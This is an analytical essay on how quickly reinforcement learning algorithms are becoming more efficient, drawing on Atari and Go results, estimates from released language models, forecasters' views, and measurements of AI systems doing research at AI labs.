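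More sample-efficient agents do not always need more compute. EfficientZero trained for 8.5 hours on four GPUs and about 512 processor cores. BBF reached about the same score with the same amount of play in ten hours on half a GPU and a single core. Schwarzer and colleagues estimate that BBF used at most a quarter of the compute, which is a compute-equivalent gain of at least 4x in 18 months.

Comparisons like this are rare. In *Resource Usage Evaluation of Discrete Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Dizon-Paradis, Wormald and colleagues (2024) note that few deep RL algorithms have been rigorously evaluated for the time or memory they use.

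### Compute savings in Go and Dota

Hernandez and Brown estimated compute savings for two game-playing projects, including DeepMind's AlphaZero, which matched its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, at Go with 8 times less compute about a year later. AlphaZero's full training run took 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's, and it reached AlphaGo Zero's level after 390,000 of its 700,000 steps. An eightfold saving is equivalent to 18 months of compute growth at 4x a year.

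The second project was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI later trained a new version from scratch, called Rerun, which reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold saving in the two months between the results is not a plausible rate of algorithmic progress. The original system had trained for ten months while the game's makers changed the rules about every two weeks and OpenAI's engineers kept altering the network. Rerun started with the final game and the final design, so much of the saving came from avoiding earlier trial and error.

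Hernandez and Brown warned against comparing these rates with their long-run figures for image recognition, because each rate came mostly from one research group over a short period. They also thought that efficiency figures understate progress, since they leave out the advances that first make a task feasible. For example, they suggested that scaling up DQN to the level of the original AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute.

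### Few runs and changing rules

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed how unreliable comparisons in deep RL could be. They trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the difference between the groups' average learning curves was statistically significant, even though both groups used the same algorithm.

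Implementation mattered at least as much. Three published implementations of TRPO, with the same network size, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the running task. PPO scored 2,790 on a hopping task with a small network and 61 with a larger one, with the other settings unchanged. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep RL paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five random seeds or fewer.

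In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined Atari 100k in the same way. They trained each of five published algorithms 100 times on every game and found that getting a reliable median score takes 50 to 100 runs. Most of the original papers had used three or five runs.

Some papers had also changed how they measured performance. Researchers normally report the score at the end of training, but the CURL paper reported the best of ten evaluations during training. This gave CURL a higher published median than DER, 0.175 to 0.161. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL. The SUNRISE paper had picked the best of eight settings separately for each game, which explained much of that method's apparent gain. On a set of simulated robot tasks, most algorithms did not consistently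 outperform the ones they had been reported to beat.

Other gains shrank but did not disappear. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) reports a median score for SPR that is 2.6 times DER's. The ratio was 2.1 when each method was run 100 times, using a re-implementation of DER with a slightly different setting. Noise cannot explain the largest advances on Atari 100k. BBF's score, for example, is almost six times DER's and comes from 50 runs per game.

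These problems also affect Dorner's trends, because one lucky training curve can set a record that stands for years. Audits have found similar differences between seeds and implementations in reinforcement learning for language models.

### Scaling laws in Starpilot and Craftax

The Atari record compares algorithms at fixed amounts of play, so it does not show how they would perform with much more compute. In October 2026, Google DeepMind published *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), which examines how one algorithm, A2C, scales. A2C is a simple algorithm from 2016 that trains a policy together with a value estimate. The study tested it on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival and exploration game, both of which generate new levels automatically.

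They fitted formulas to small runs and used them to predict performance and the best batch size, learning rate and model size at ten times the compute. The predicted batch sizes and learning rates gave scores within about 2% of the best found. The predicted model size was 31% too large for Starpilot and 3% too large for Craftax, with little loss of performance in either game.

To measure performance, Zheng and colleagues adapted Elo ratings from chess. They gave every pair of agents the same set of levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and calculated ratings from the results. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, so an agent with ten times the compute of another would win about 80% of the time. Average game scores were much less predictable, and in Craftax they did not follow a straight line even in the small runs.

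Zheng and colleagues then used 10¹⁹ FLOP on each game, 100 times more than the largest runs used to fit the performance formulas. The predictions were about 80 Elo points too high in both games, or about 11 percentage points in win rate. The agents performed as well as the formulas had predicted for slightly less than half the compute. This is good for an extrapolation, but the error is about as large as the twofold saving that MiniMax reported for CISPO.

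The Craftax agent scored 54.0% of the maximum, compared with a previous published best of 20.6%. It used an old algorithm, well-chosen settings and a lot of compute, playing 135 billion frames, while the earlier agent had used 4 billion. Zheng and colleagues were trying to save compute rather than samples, so their result doesn't contradict the Atari results.

They nevertheless doubt that such laws exist for arbitrary environments. In Craftax, a larger model did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵. The likely reason is that agents first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting when they discovered that entering the dungeon brought more reward. Replacing one skill with another required little extra capacity, and the smaller model could play more frames with the same compute. A smooth overall trend can hide such reversals. The study also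 covers only one algorithm, so it does not show whether a better one would shift the line or make it steeper.

### Applying the record to language models

An Atari simulator takes little computation to run, whereas a language model has to generate every rollout itself, which often takes more than half of the training time. Saving samples should therefore be more valuable for language models, but only if the method does not add too much training. Suppose a developer used ten times fewer samples, as researchers did by retuning Rainbow. In one case that Dorner cites, the computation per sample rose 32-fold. If this meant 32 times as many updates on each rollout, the arithmetic for each token in the original run would rise from 8 operations per parameter (2 for generation and 6 for training) to (2 + 32 × 6)/10, or about 19. If generation had taken 70% of the original run's time, the new run would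 take about as long.

Language models may also have less left to gain because pre-training has already taught them so much. An Atari agent starts with random weights and has to learn to interpret the screen while it learns to play. Much of the historical gain came from helping agents learn to interpret the screen. For example, removing the self-prediction objective from BBF lowered its score substantially. Dorner's figures are consistent with this, since sample efficiency doubled every 5 months on average for robots that saw images and every 11 months for those that received their exact state. But the image-based benchmark was only about two years old, and many researchers working on it were specifically trying to save samples.

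This argument applies mainly to tasks that pre-training covers well. *AtariBench* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take both images and text, on Atari games. Agents trained by RL for each specific game ranked first on 14 of the 16 games compared. The models' general knowledge evidently did not make up for their lack of practice, so on unfamiliar agent tasks a language model's starting point may be closer to an Atari agent's. The comparison does not show how quickly the language models would have learned if they had also been trained on the games.

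Developers can also restart a language model's attempt from any point in its text, show the model an error message, or sample hundreds of attempts at the same problem, options that were mostly unavailable with Atari agents. Outcome rewards use little of the information this provides. RL for language models may therefore be at the stage Atari 100k had reached in 2019, when researchers had only begun to work on sample efficiency and large gains were still easy to find. If it followed the same course, it would improve rapidly for a few years and then slow down.

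Using Atari and Go as the reference class also introduces bias, since researchers measure progress on them partly because they made progress there. Hernandez and Brown expected similar rates on other tasks with heavy investment and clear advances, which would include maths and coding today, but said the same techniques might bring only small gains on some reasoning tasks. Forecasters who use the Atari trend of 1.6x to 2.3x a year to estimate compute savings should probably lower it, because it measures savings in samples rather than compute, comes from a field chosen for its success, and includes gains from learning to interpret images, which language models no longer need.

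## Estimates from released models: how fast training software improves

Released language models offer more direct evidence than the Atari record, which comes from an older field, because observers can compare the models' scores, release dates and training compute. Most estimates based on these comparisons suggest that training software becomes several times more efficient each year, and one prominent recent guess is 10x. But none of them measures RL algorithms separately. They also include gains from better data and from copying stronger models, and they mostly reflect pre-training.

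### How observers infer efficiency

The simplest method is to fix a level of capability and look for models that reach it with less and less compute. If one model needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a score and another needed 10²⁴ a year later, efficiency improved 10x in that year.

A second method fits an equation to many models at once, such as

score = a + b · log₁₀(compute) + c · date

Here b is the number of points gained from ten times more compute, and c is the number gained from a year of progress at the same compute. The yearly efficiency gain is 10^(c/b). If ten times more compute adds 10 points and a year adds 5, the gain is 10^0.5, or about 3.2x.

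*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) applied a version of this equation to 809 models, with an extra term for each major developer. With the shared methods of two years earlier, developers would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match the scores of models from late 2024 and early 2025, or 11 times as much on a hard maths test. Those gains are about 3.5x and 4.4x a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods.

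Their results also show how easily such estimates can go wrong. Some developers of smaller models were up to 61 times as efficient as others. If the more efficient developers release more of the later models, an equation without developer terms would treat differences between developers as progress over time. Even after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

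The first method is fragile because it often relies on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

Both methods also need compute figures, which are especially scarce for post-training. A model that has had a lot of RL can look efficient because the estimate leaves out part of its compute. The figures usually omit the compute that went into a teacher model too, as with Phi-4-reasoning. Scores also rise when models think for longer before answering, or when developers train them specifically for the tests.

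### What adding RL was worth

In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted a curve to the compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the match required about nine times GPT-4o's compute. The reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the compute.

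Across several pairs of models and three maths and science tests, the compute-equivalent gain ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, training and longer thinking contributed about equally. The two gains multiply, so an even split of a 10x gain is about 3.2x each. Training's contribution is probably overstated, because even without extended thinking the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

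The choice of pairs is another source of error. Ho and Berg had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. This is more plausible now, because Anthropic later disclosed that the two had nearly identical pre-training losses. They were less sure about o3, which OpenAI may have built on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The gain also varied by task, and reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks they checked.

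This 10x is the gain from adding RL and longer thinking to a model that had neither. It isn't a yearly rate, and a developer who already uses RL cannot make the same gain again. The estimate also doesn't depend on how efficient the RL was. If OpenAI had found an algorithm that produced the same o1 with half the RL compute, the estimate would still be about 9x, because it is based on o1's score and GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

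Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster improvement on three metrics after reasoning models arrived, concentrated in programming and maths, where programs can easily check the answers. But developers were rapidly increasing RL compute at the same time, so this doesn't show how much the algorithms contributed.

### Yearly estimates

The usual historical figure is 3x a year, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 from language models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training, and with updated data its 95% interval runs from 1.5x to 64x. Their equation assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Ho later called this assumption clearly false and cited Parker Whitfill's calculation that growth could be up to nine times slower than the study estimated.

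The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, found much faster progress from 2023 to 2025. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each of several capability levels. That compute fell 16x a year by the median trend and about 60x by a weighted average, which means it halved every two to three months. The paper's overall forecast for the following year was a 20x reduction, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

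These figures measure how quickly developers can catch up, partly through distillation, with a level that someone has already reached. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, fell 50-fold, but at the frontier compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance. The best recent model in their data was GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, so this result shows little about RL.

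In February 2026, Ho guessed that all training software improves 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. His guess includes post-training, but he wrote that there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend reliably. The only yearly figure he listed for post-training was Anthropic's informal estimate of 3x, which came with no reasoning.

More recent publications have not filled this gap:

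- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x a year, citing research from 2024.
- *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance from August, still gives a range of 3x to 60x.
- Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates in October. The result was about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x, but it mainly concerns the compute needed to run models, and none of the four estimates isolates RL.

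Epoch AI's own list of its research, *AI software progress*, showed no newer yearly estimate in late November 2026.

### Gains that grow with scale

If efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho found it hard to believe that algorithms alone could produce this gain, since the two models are not very different in design. One possible explanation is that a few innovations became more valuable as developers added compute.

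The 2024 estimate of 3x a year implies a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from two changes: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which gave 352x at 2023 compute levels, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, which gave 3.7x at those levels. The other changes in their total gave a combined 2.6x.

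Both large gains increase with compute, so the usual method counts some of the growth in compute as progress in algorithms. As Steven Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), developers who switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only added compute would still seem to be improving their algorithms.

The total is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. When they varied the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's scaling exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The same two algorithmic changes still accounted for most of the total.

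Their study does not cover RL, so applying the result there is speculative. The closest evidence is ScaleRL's steeper curve, which Ho cites as an example of scale-dependence in RL. If the advantage of better RL algorithms does grow with compute, some of their apparent progress in 2024 and 2025 came from the growth in compute. Suppose a new method's advantage over an old one increases by half with every tenfold increase in compute. When RL compute was growing at least 250x a year, that advantage would have grown at least 2.6x a year without any new ideas. With compute growing 4x a year, it would grow only 1.3x a year. For a developer who already uses the new method, even that 1.3x is not an extra gain, because the return on their compute already includes it.

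Slower compute growth might also delay new discoveries. Forethought argues that scale-dependent improvements are easier to notice in larger experiments, where their advantage is bigger. The same argument implies that each increase in scale could reveal algorithms that past trends don't predict, so the effect on future progress could be positive or negative.

### Gains from better data

The other explanation is that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, makes this argument, and Ho finds it partly convincing. Developers have moved from largely unfiltered web pages to carefully processed and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, a data supplier, has had revenue of over $1 billion.

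*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this by training small models on different combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12x gain and the newest recipe gave 3.7x. The combined gain was 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, well below the 44x expected from multiplying the two separate gains. Patel and Han measured performance on fairly easy tests. They also note that many gains over the last two years came from RL, which they did not test.

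In RL, improvements in data come from better tasks and environments. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) judges that RL has probably become considerably more efficient since o1 and o3, largely because its tasks have become better and more diverse, but it gives no yearly rate. If that judgment is right, it could help explain why released models seem to improve so much faster than controlled experiments with fixed tasks suggest.

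When compute growth slows, scale-dependent gains would slow too, but gains from better tasks could continue for as long as developers can find or build them. Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependence does, though better RL algorithms could also explain it.

### Which numbers apply to RL algorithms

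Forecasters have to derive a yearly rate for RL algorithms. One way is to start with Ho's estimate of 10x a year for all training software and remove the part that comes from data. In Patel and Han's experiment, model recipes accounted for about a third of the separate gains on a logarithmic scale. If RL software improves 10x a year and algorithms contribute the same share, the algorithms improve about 2.2x a year. Ho's interval of 2x to 50x becomes 1.3x to 3.9x. If compute grows 4x a year, effective compute would then grow tenfold in about 13 months (10 to 17 months over that interval), compared with 20 months from compute growth alone.

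This is an illustration, not an estimate from RL data, because the 10x covers pre-training as well as RL and the one-third share comes from very small pre-training runs. RL algorithms could also improve faster than training software as a whole. For example, if RL takes half of the training budget, a tenfold gain in its efficiency cuts the total cost by 45%, an overall gain of only 1.8x.

The older estimate of 3x a year comes from another kind of training, so it is at best a rough comparison, and much of that improvement may depend on compute growth. The catch-up rate of 16x to 60x helps predict how soon a follower can match a leading model, but it would greatly overstate what the leader can expect to gain from better RL algorithms.

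Researchers could measure this improvement directly by applying Patel and Han's approach to RL. They would train the same base model on the same tasks with the RL methods of successive years, at several levels of compute. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

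## Forecasters' judgements: how much gain they expect once compute growth slows

Since nobody has run that experiment, predictions about RL algorithms depend heavily on judgement. Several people who follow the field closely have described what they expect once RL compute can no longer grow tenfold every few months, but none gives a yearly rate for RL algorithms alone. The closest figure is Anthropic's informal estimate that post-training as a whole becomes 3x more efficient each year. Most of the other forecasts concern compute or all algorithms together, and most predate autumn 2026, when developers began publishing figures on how much research their own AI systems were doing.

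### Expectations after the slowdown

Writing for Epoch AI in May 2025, Josh You forecast that growth in RL compute would slow. He allowed that better data or algorithms could sustain progress after that, but did not estimate how much either would contribute. He was more confident about the next few models. He thought o3 was very likely not at the ceiling in either scale or capability, because OpenAI's researchers and Dario Amodei expected to scale up much further and knew about upcoming models.

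Amodei wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on RL instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the figure to hundreds of millions or billions. He called this a "crossover point", where a new method improves quickly because it is still early on its scaling curve. No company could soon repeat the thousandfold increase from $1 million to $1 billion, so his account also implies an eventual slowdown.

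Toby Ord was more pessimistic. In October 2025 he expected perhaps one more tenfold increase in RL compute beyond GPT-5, after which scaling RL would no longer be cheap. A tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9% if RL starts at 1% of pre-training compute, but multiplies it by 5.5 if the two start equal. Ord estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training, which could not happen again. He expected developers to rely instead on letting models think for longer, which raises the cost of every query. Ord took the efficiency of existing RL methods as given, so his forecast doesn't account for gains from better methods.

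Vladimir Nesov, who replied to Ord, thought that funding would limit all training compute, whichever stage of training used it. By his figures, the cost of training had been rising about sixfold every two years and compute twelvefold (3.5x a year), with lower numerical precision perhaps adding another doubling every two years. A one-gigawatt system cost an AI company about $10 billion a year in 2026, so at the same growth rate its successors would cost $60 billion a year in 2028 and $360 billion in 2030. He thought this pace could last two or three more years at most, after which compute would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper.

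That would make a better algorithm more useful. If compute grew only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which Epoch AI puts at 49% a year, doubling the efficiency of RL would be equivalent to 21 months of compute growth, compared with six months if compute grew 4x a year. But there was little sign of a financing limit in early 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in the first part of 2026. He was unsure whether Anthropic, which accounted for much of the acceleration, could keep growing that quickly.

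Nesov also disagreed with Ord about what RL is for. He suggested that for abilities that both pre-training and RL can teach, the best share for RL might be only 5% of a budget of 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers might still give it 70%, because models cannot learn some skills from natural text. Ord's comparison measures how well RL substitutes for pre-training, so it matters less if developers mainly use RL to teach what pre-training cannot.

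Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is the only one of these forecasters to give a rate for algorithms. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), he guessed that algorithmic progress of all kinds multiplied effective compute by about 4.5 a year and that training compute would grow 3.5x a year, for a combined 16x. He estimated the 4.5x roughly, by comparing recent gains from extra compute with gains he believed were algorithmic, and was sympathetic to much higher figures. It includes better RL code and data filtering, but not the mass building of environments by hand. He expected RL to use up the available compute fairly soon, with room for about 30 times more than o3 had used, but thought that far more algorithmic progress would still be possible.

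Later in 2025, in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt rejected some people's argument that AI companies had been training on poor environments and that good ones would soon produce a jump. He believed that better environments had already driven a substantial part of progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements were needed just to stay on trend. The same reasoning applies to update rules and exploration methods. A forecaster who starts from 4.5x a year and adds a bonus for a promising new algorithm is probably counting some of the progress twice.

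Greenblatt also wrote that a 4x gain in effective compute is worth only about half a year of progress, whereas the arithmetic used so far makes it worth a year. His estimate is based on growth in effective compute, which at 16x a year takes six months to grow 4x. The earlier arithmetic is based on growth in actual compute, which is 4x a year.

The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts how quickly AI will speed up its own development. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), Greenblatt wrote that, as he understood the project's model, overall AI progress would double if AI made research labour about eight times as fast. His own guess was five times. Both figures describe AI research as a whole.

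### Stated and implied rates

The table also includes two estimates that Anson Ho of Epoch AI published or cited in February 2026. A blank cell means the forecast has no number for algorithmic gains.

| Forecaster | Date | What the forecast covers | Yearly efficiency gain | Effective growth if compute grows 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josh You | May 2025 | RL compute | | |
| Ryan Greenblatt | May 2025 | All algorithms, without hand-built environments | 4.5x | 18x |
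| Toby Ord | October 2025 | RL compute with existing methods | | |
| Vladimir Nesov | 2025 | Total training compute | | |
| Anthropic, cited by Ho | By February 2026 | Post-training | 3x | 12x |
| Anson Ho | February 2026 | All training software, with data | 10x (2x to 50x) | 40x (8x to 200x) |
| AI Futures Project, as Greenblatt understands it | April 2026 | Speed of AI research | | |

The figures in the last column are too high for RL algorithms alone, because every rate in the table includes other improvements. In Patel and Han's pre-training experiment, algorithms contributed a third of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the same share applied to Anthropic's 3x, algorithms would improve by about 1.5x a year, and effective compute would grow tenfold in about 16 months, compared with 20 months from compute alone. The same calculation from Ho's 10x gives 2.2x a year and 13 months. Both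 results are rough illustrations of what the forecasts imply.

### What a tenfold gain is worth on Ord's estimate

Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much RL compute improves a model about as much as letting it use three times as many reasoning tokens. A method that made RL ten times as efficient would therefore let a developer reach the same score, on the same training budget, with about a third of the tokens per answer. Because the saving recurs with every query, it is large for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

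The expected gain is less impressive when measured in benchmark scores. On Ord's rounded figures, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raises a model's AIME score from 20% to 80%, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. In this middle range, a year of compute growth at 4x would add 9 points, or 13.5 if algorithms also doubled in efficiency that year. If compute kept growing at its earlier pace of tenfold every four months, the gain would be 45 points a year.

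If Ord is right that RL compute has to grow as the cube of pre-training compute to give the same improvement, a tenfold RL gain would be worth multiplying pre-training compute by 2.2. If the power is instead between 1.5 and 2, as Jacob Hilton guesses, the gain would be worth multiplying it by 3.2 to 4.6.

If RL scales this poorly, algorithms that only multiply its efficiency will help as little as extra chips do. Larger gains would require algorithms that change the slope of the scaling curve or raise its ceiling.

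### Whether forecasters may assume better algorithms

Commenters on Ord's essay disputed who bears the burden of proof. One argued that when the cause of a trend is about to run out, it is a mistake to assume that a new cause will arrive in time to continue it. In this commenter's view, more researchers and money make new ideas more likely, but nobody can say how much of either a particular idea requires. The commenter added that researchers had worked on RL for decades, that anyone could have made it vastly more efficient seven years earlier, and that a breakthrough might take two years or 200.

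Another commenter accepted much of this but doubted that outsiders had enough information to judge. AI companies have strong reasons to keep RL improvements secret, and they rarely publish failures. This commenter also pointed to the ScaleRL study by Khatri and colleagues and to Tan and colleagues' work on model size as signs that RL for reasoning might behave differently from the older RL used to make chatbots helpful. If the training recipe matters that much, companies may already have better ones. The sceptic asked why ingredients such as tasks that programs can check would produce a sudden gain now, when developers had already been using them.

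The sceptic is right not to expect a breakthrough. Keeping up the pace set between o1 and o3 would take efficiency gains of at least 63x a year, and past progress in deep RL and language models gives no reason to expect gains that large. But researchers have steadily made RL more efficient through many separate changes. The gains on Atari games, for example, came from several discoveries. A forecast of moderate improvement only assumes that this work will continue, and we would need a reason to expect it to stop.

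Greenblatt counted perhaps two advances in the past 20 years or so that massively broke the trend in AI: deep learning at scale and, more tentatively, generative pre-training. That suggests a rough base rate of one every ten years, though he was also sympathetic to one every seven or every 20. This range implies a roughly 5% to 14% chance of such an advance in any year, though not necessarily in RL.

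The sceptic also asked why researchers would need many chips to find a better algorithm, since they could test it on a few first. Khatri and colleagues' results largely answer this, because some of the settings that did best in long runs looked poor in short ones.

The argument from secrecy gained some support in November 2026. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research with access to internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with the stated aim of removing information that could speed up other developers. So Anthropic has unpublished knowledge that it considers valuable to competitors, but this may concern data, infrastructure or future plans rather than RL algorithms.

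Secret methods also give less reason for optimism than they seem to, because once a company releases a model trained with one, the improvement shows up in the model's scores and is already included in estimates such as Ho's. Only methods used in unreleased models could add to those estimates. Publication bias, by contrast, would make RL research look more productive than it is, because failures stay hidden. ScaleRL only combined known methods, so a developer who already has a similar recipe cannot gain much from it.

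The second commenter proposed that the sceptic be judged right if RL-trained models showed no substantial gains within 18 to 24 months. Substantial gains would not refute the sceptic, however, because they could come from extra compute or better tasks while the algorithms stayed much the same.

### Research by AI systems

Most of the forecasts in the table date from before AI systems did much research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

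*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. One Claude model investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task and another assigned the rating, so Claude was rating its own contribution. The index measures how much of the work Claude leads and doesn't measure how much faster the work goes.

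OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs models.

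These two results have opposite implications for RL. Many of the largest measured gains came from finding faults, such as the rounding mismatch between the generation and training programs, and agents that watch training runs closely could catch such faults earlier. But generation often takes more than half of an RL run's time, and speeding it up requires the kind of code that is hardest for the agents.

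METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks and falling to 1.4x when it includes other companies' models. The result still surprised some forecasters, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

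If research on RL algorithms also went twice as fast, a yearly gain of 2.2x would become 4.8x. With compute growing 4x a year, effective compute would grow tenfold in about 9 months instead of 13. With the lower speed-up of 1.4x, tenfold growth would take 11 months.

Another explanation would undermine that calculation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observed in November 2026 that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's sped up similarly only in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore be the same one-off gain from large-scale RL, arriving later. If so, it would be little evidence of AI doing research, and it would fade as Anthropic ran out of room to expand RL.

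METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. That may not fully answer nostalgebraist, since a company can greatly expand RL by moving compute out of pre-training, even if its total compute grows no faster. METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute in each area, so it may have ruled this out, but the redactions make it hard for anyone else to check.

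### Compute for experiments

Even very capable agents have to test their ideas, and a careful comparison of two RL methods at ScaleRL's largest scale would take over a million chip-hours. Developers also could not free much compute for experiments by cutting back final training runs, because those runs already use only a small share of research compute.

OpenAI's figures suggest that chips were already scarce in 2026. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but that the company's available compute had also grown significantly. OpenAI calls compute a gating factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. That month, it restricted its most capable model, Astra, to more secure systems. In the following week, the chips allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but those allocated to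 other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop, so researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt to separate the two inputs:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling labour alone raises the pace by 46%, doubling compute alone raises it by 37%, and doubling both doubles it. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for them. Counting that extra compute separately reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

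The same formula can be used to estimate how much more research labour it would take for better algorithms to replace the lost growth in RL compute. If algorithms now improve 2.2x a year, research would have to go about 5.3 times as fast for them to improve 63x a year. That would take 20 times as much labour with no extra research compute, or 6.6 times as much with four times the compute. The true requirement is probably higher, because the formula as used here does not account for ideas becoming harder to find.

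Labour on that scale may soon be available. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 standard eight-hour days for every day that a human researcher worked. If an hour of agent work were worth as much as an hour of human work, total labour would already be about four times what the human researchers supply alone. That assumption is generous, because people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. But the figures are changing quickly. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

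More agents would not speed up research in proportion to their number. A July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI argues that even millions of virtual researchers could be limited by how well they can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. RL research seems especially prone to this problem because its improvements often overlap. Agents working separately might find many ways to fix the same inefficiency, and they would need further large runs to learn which gains add up.
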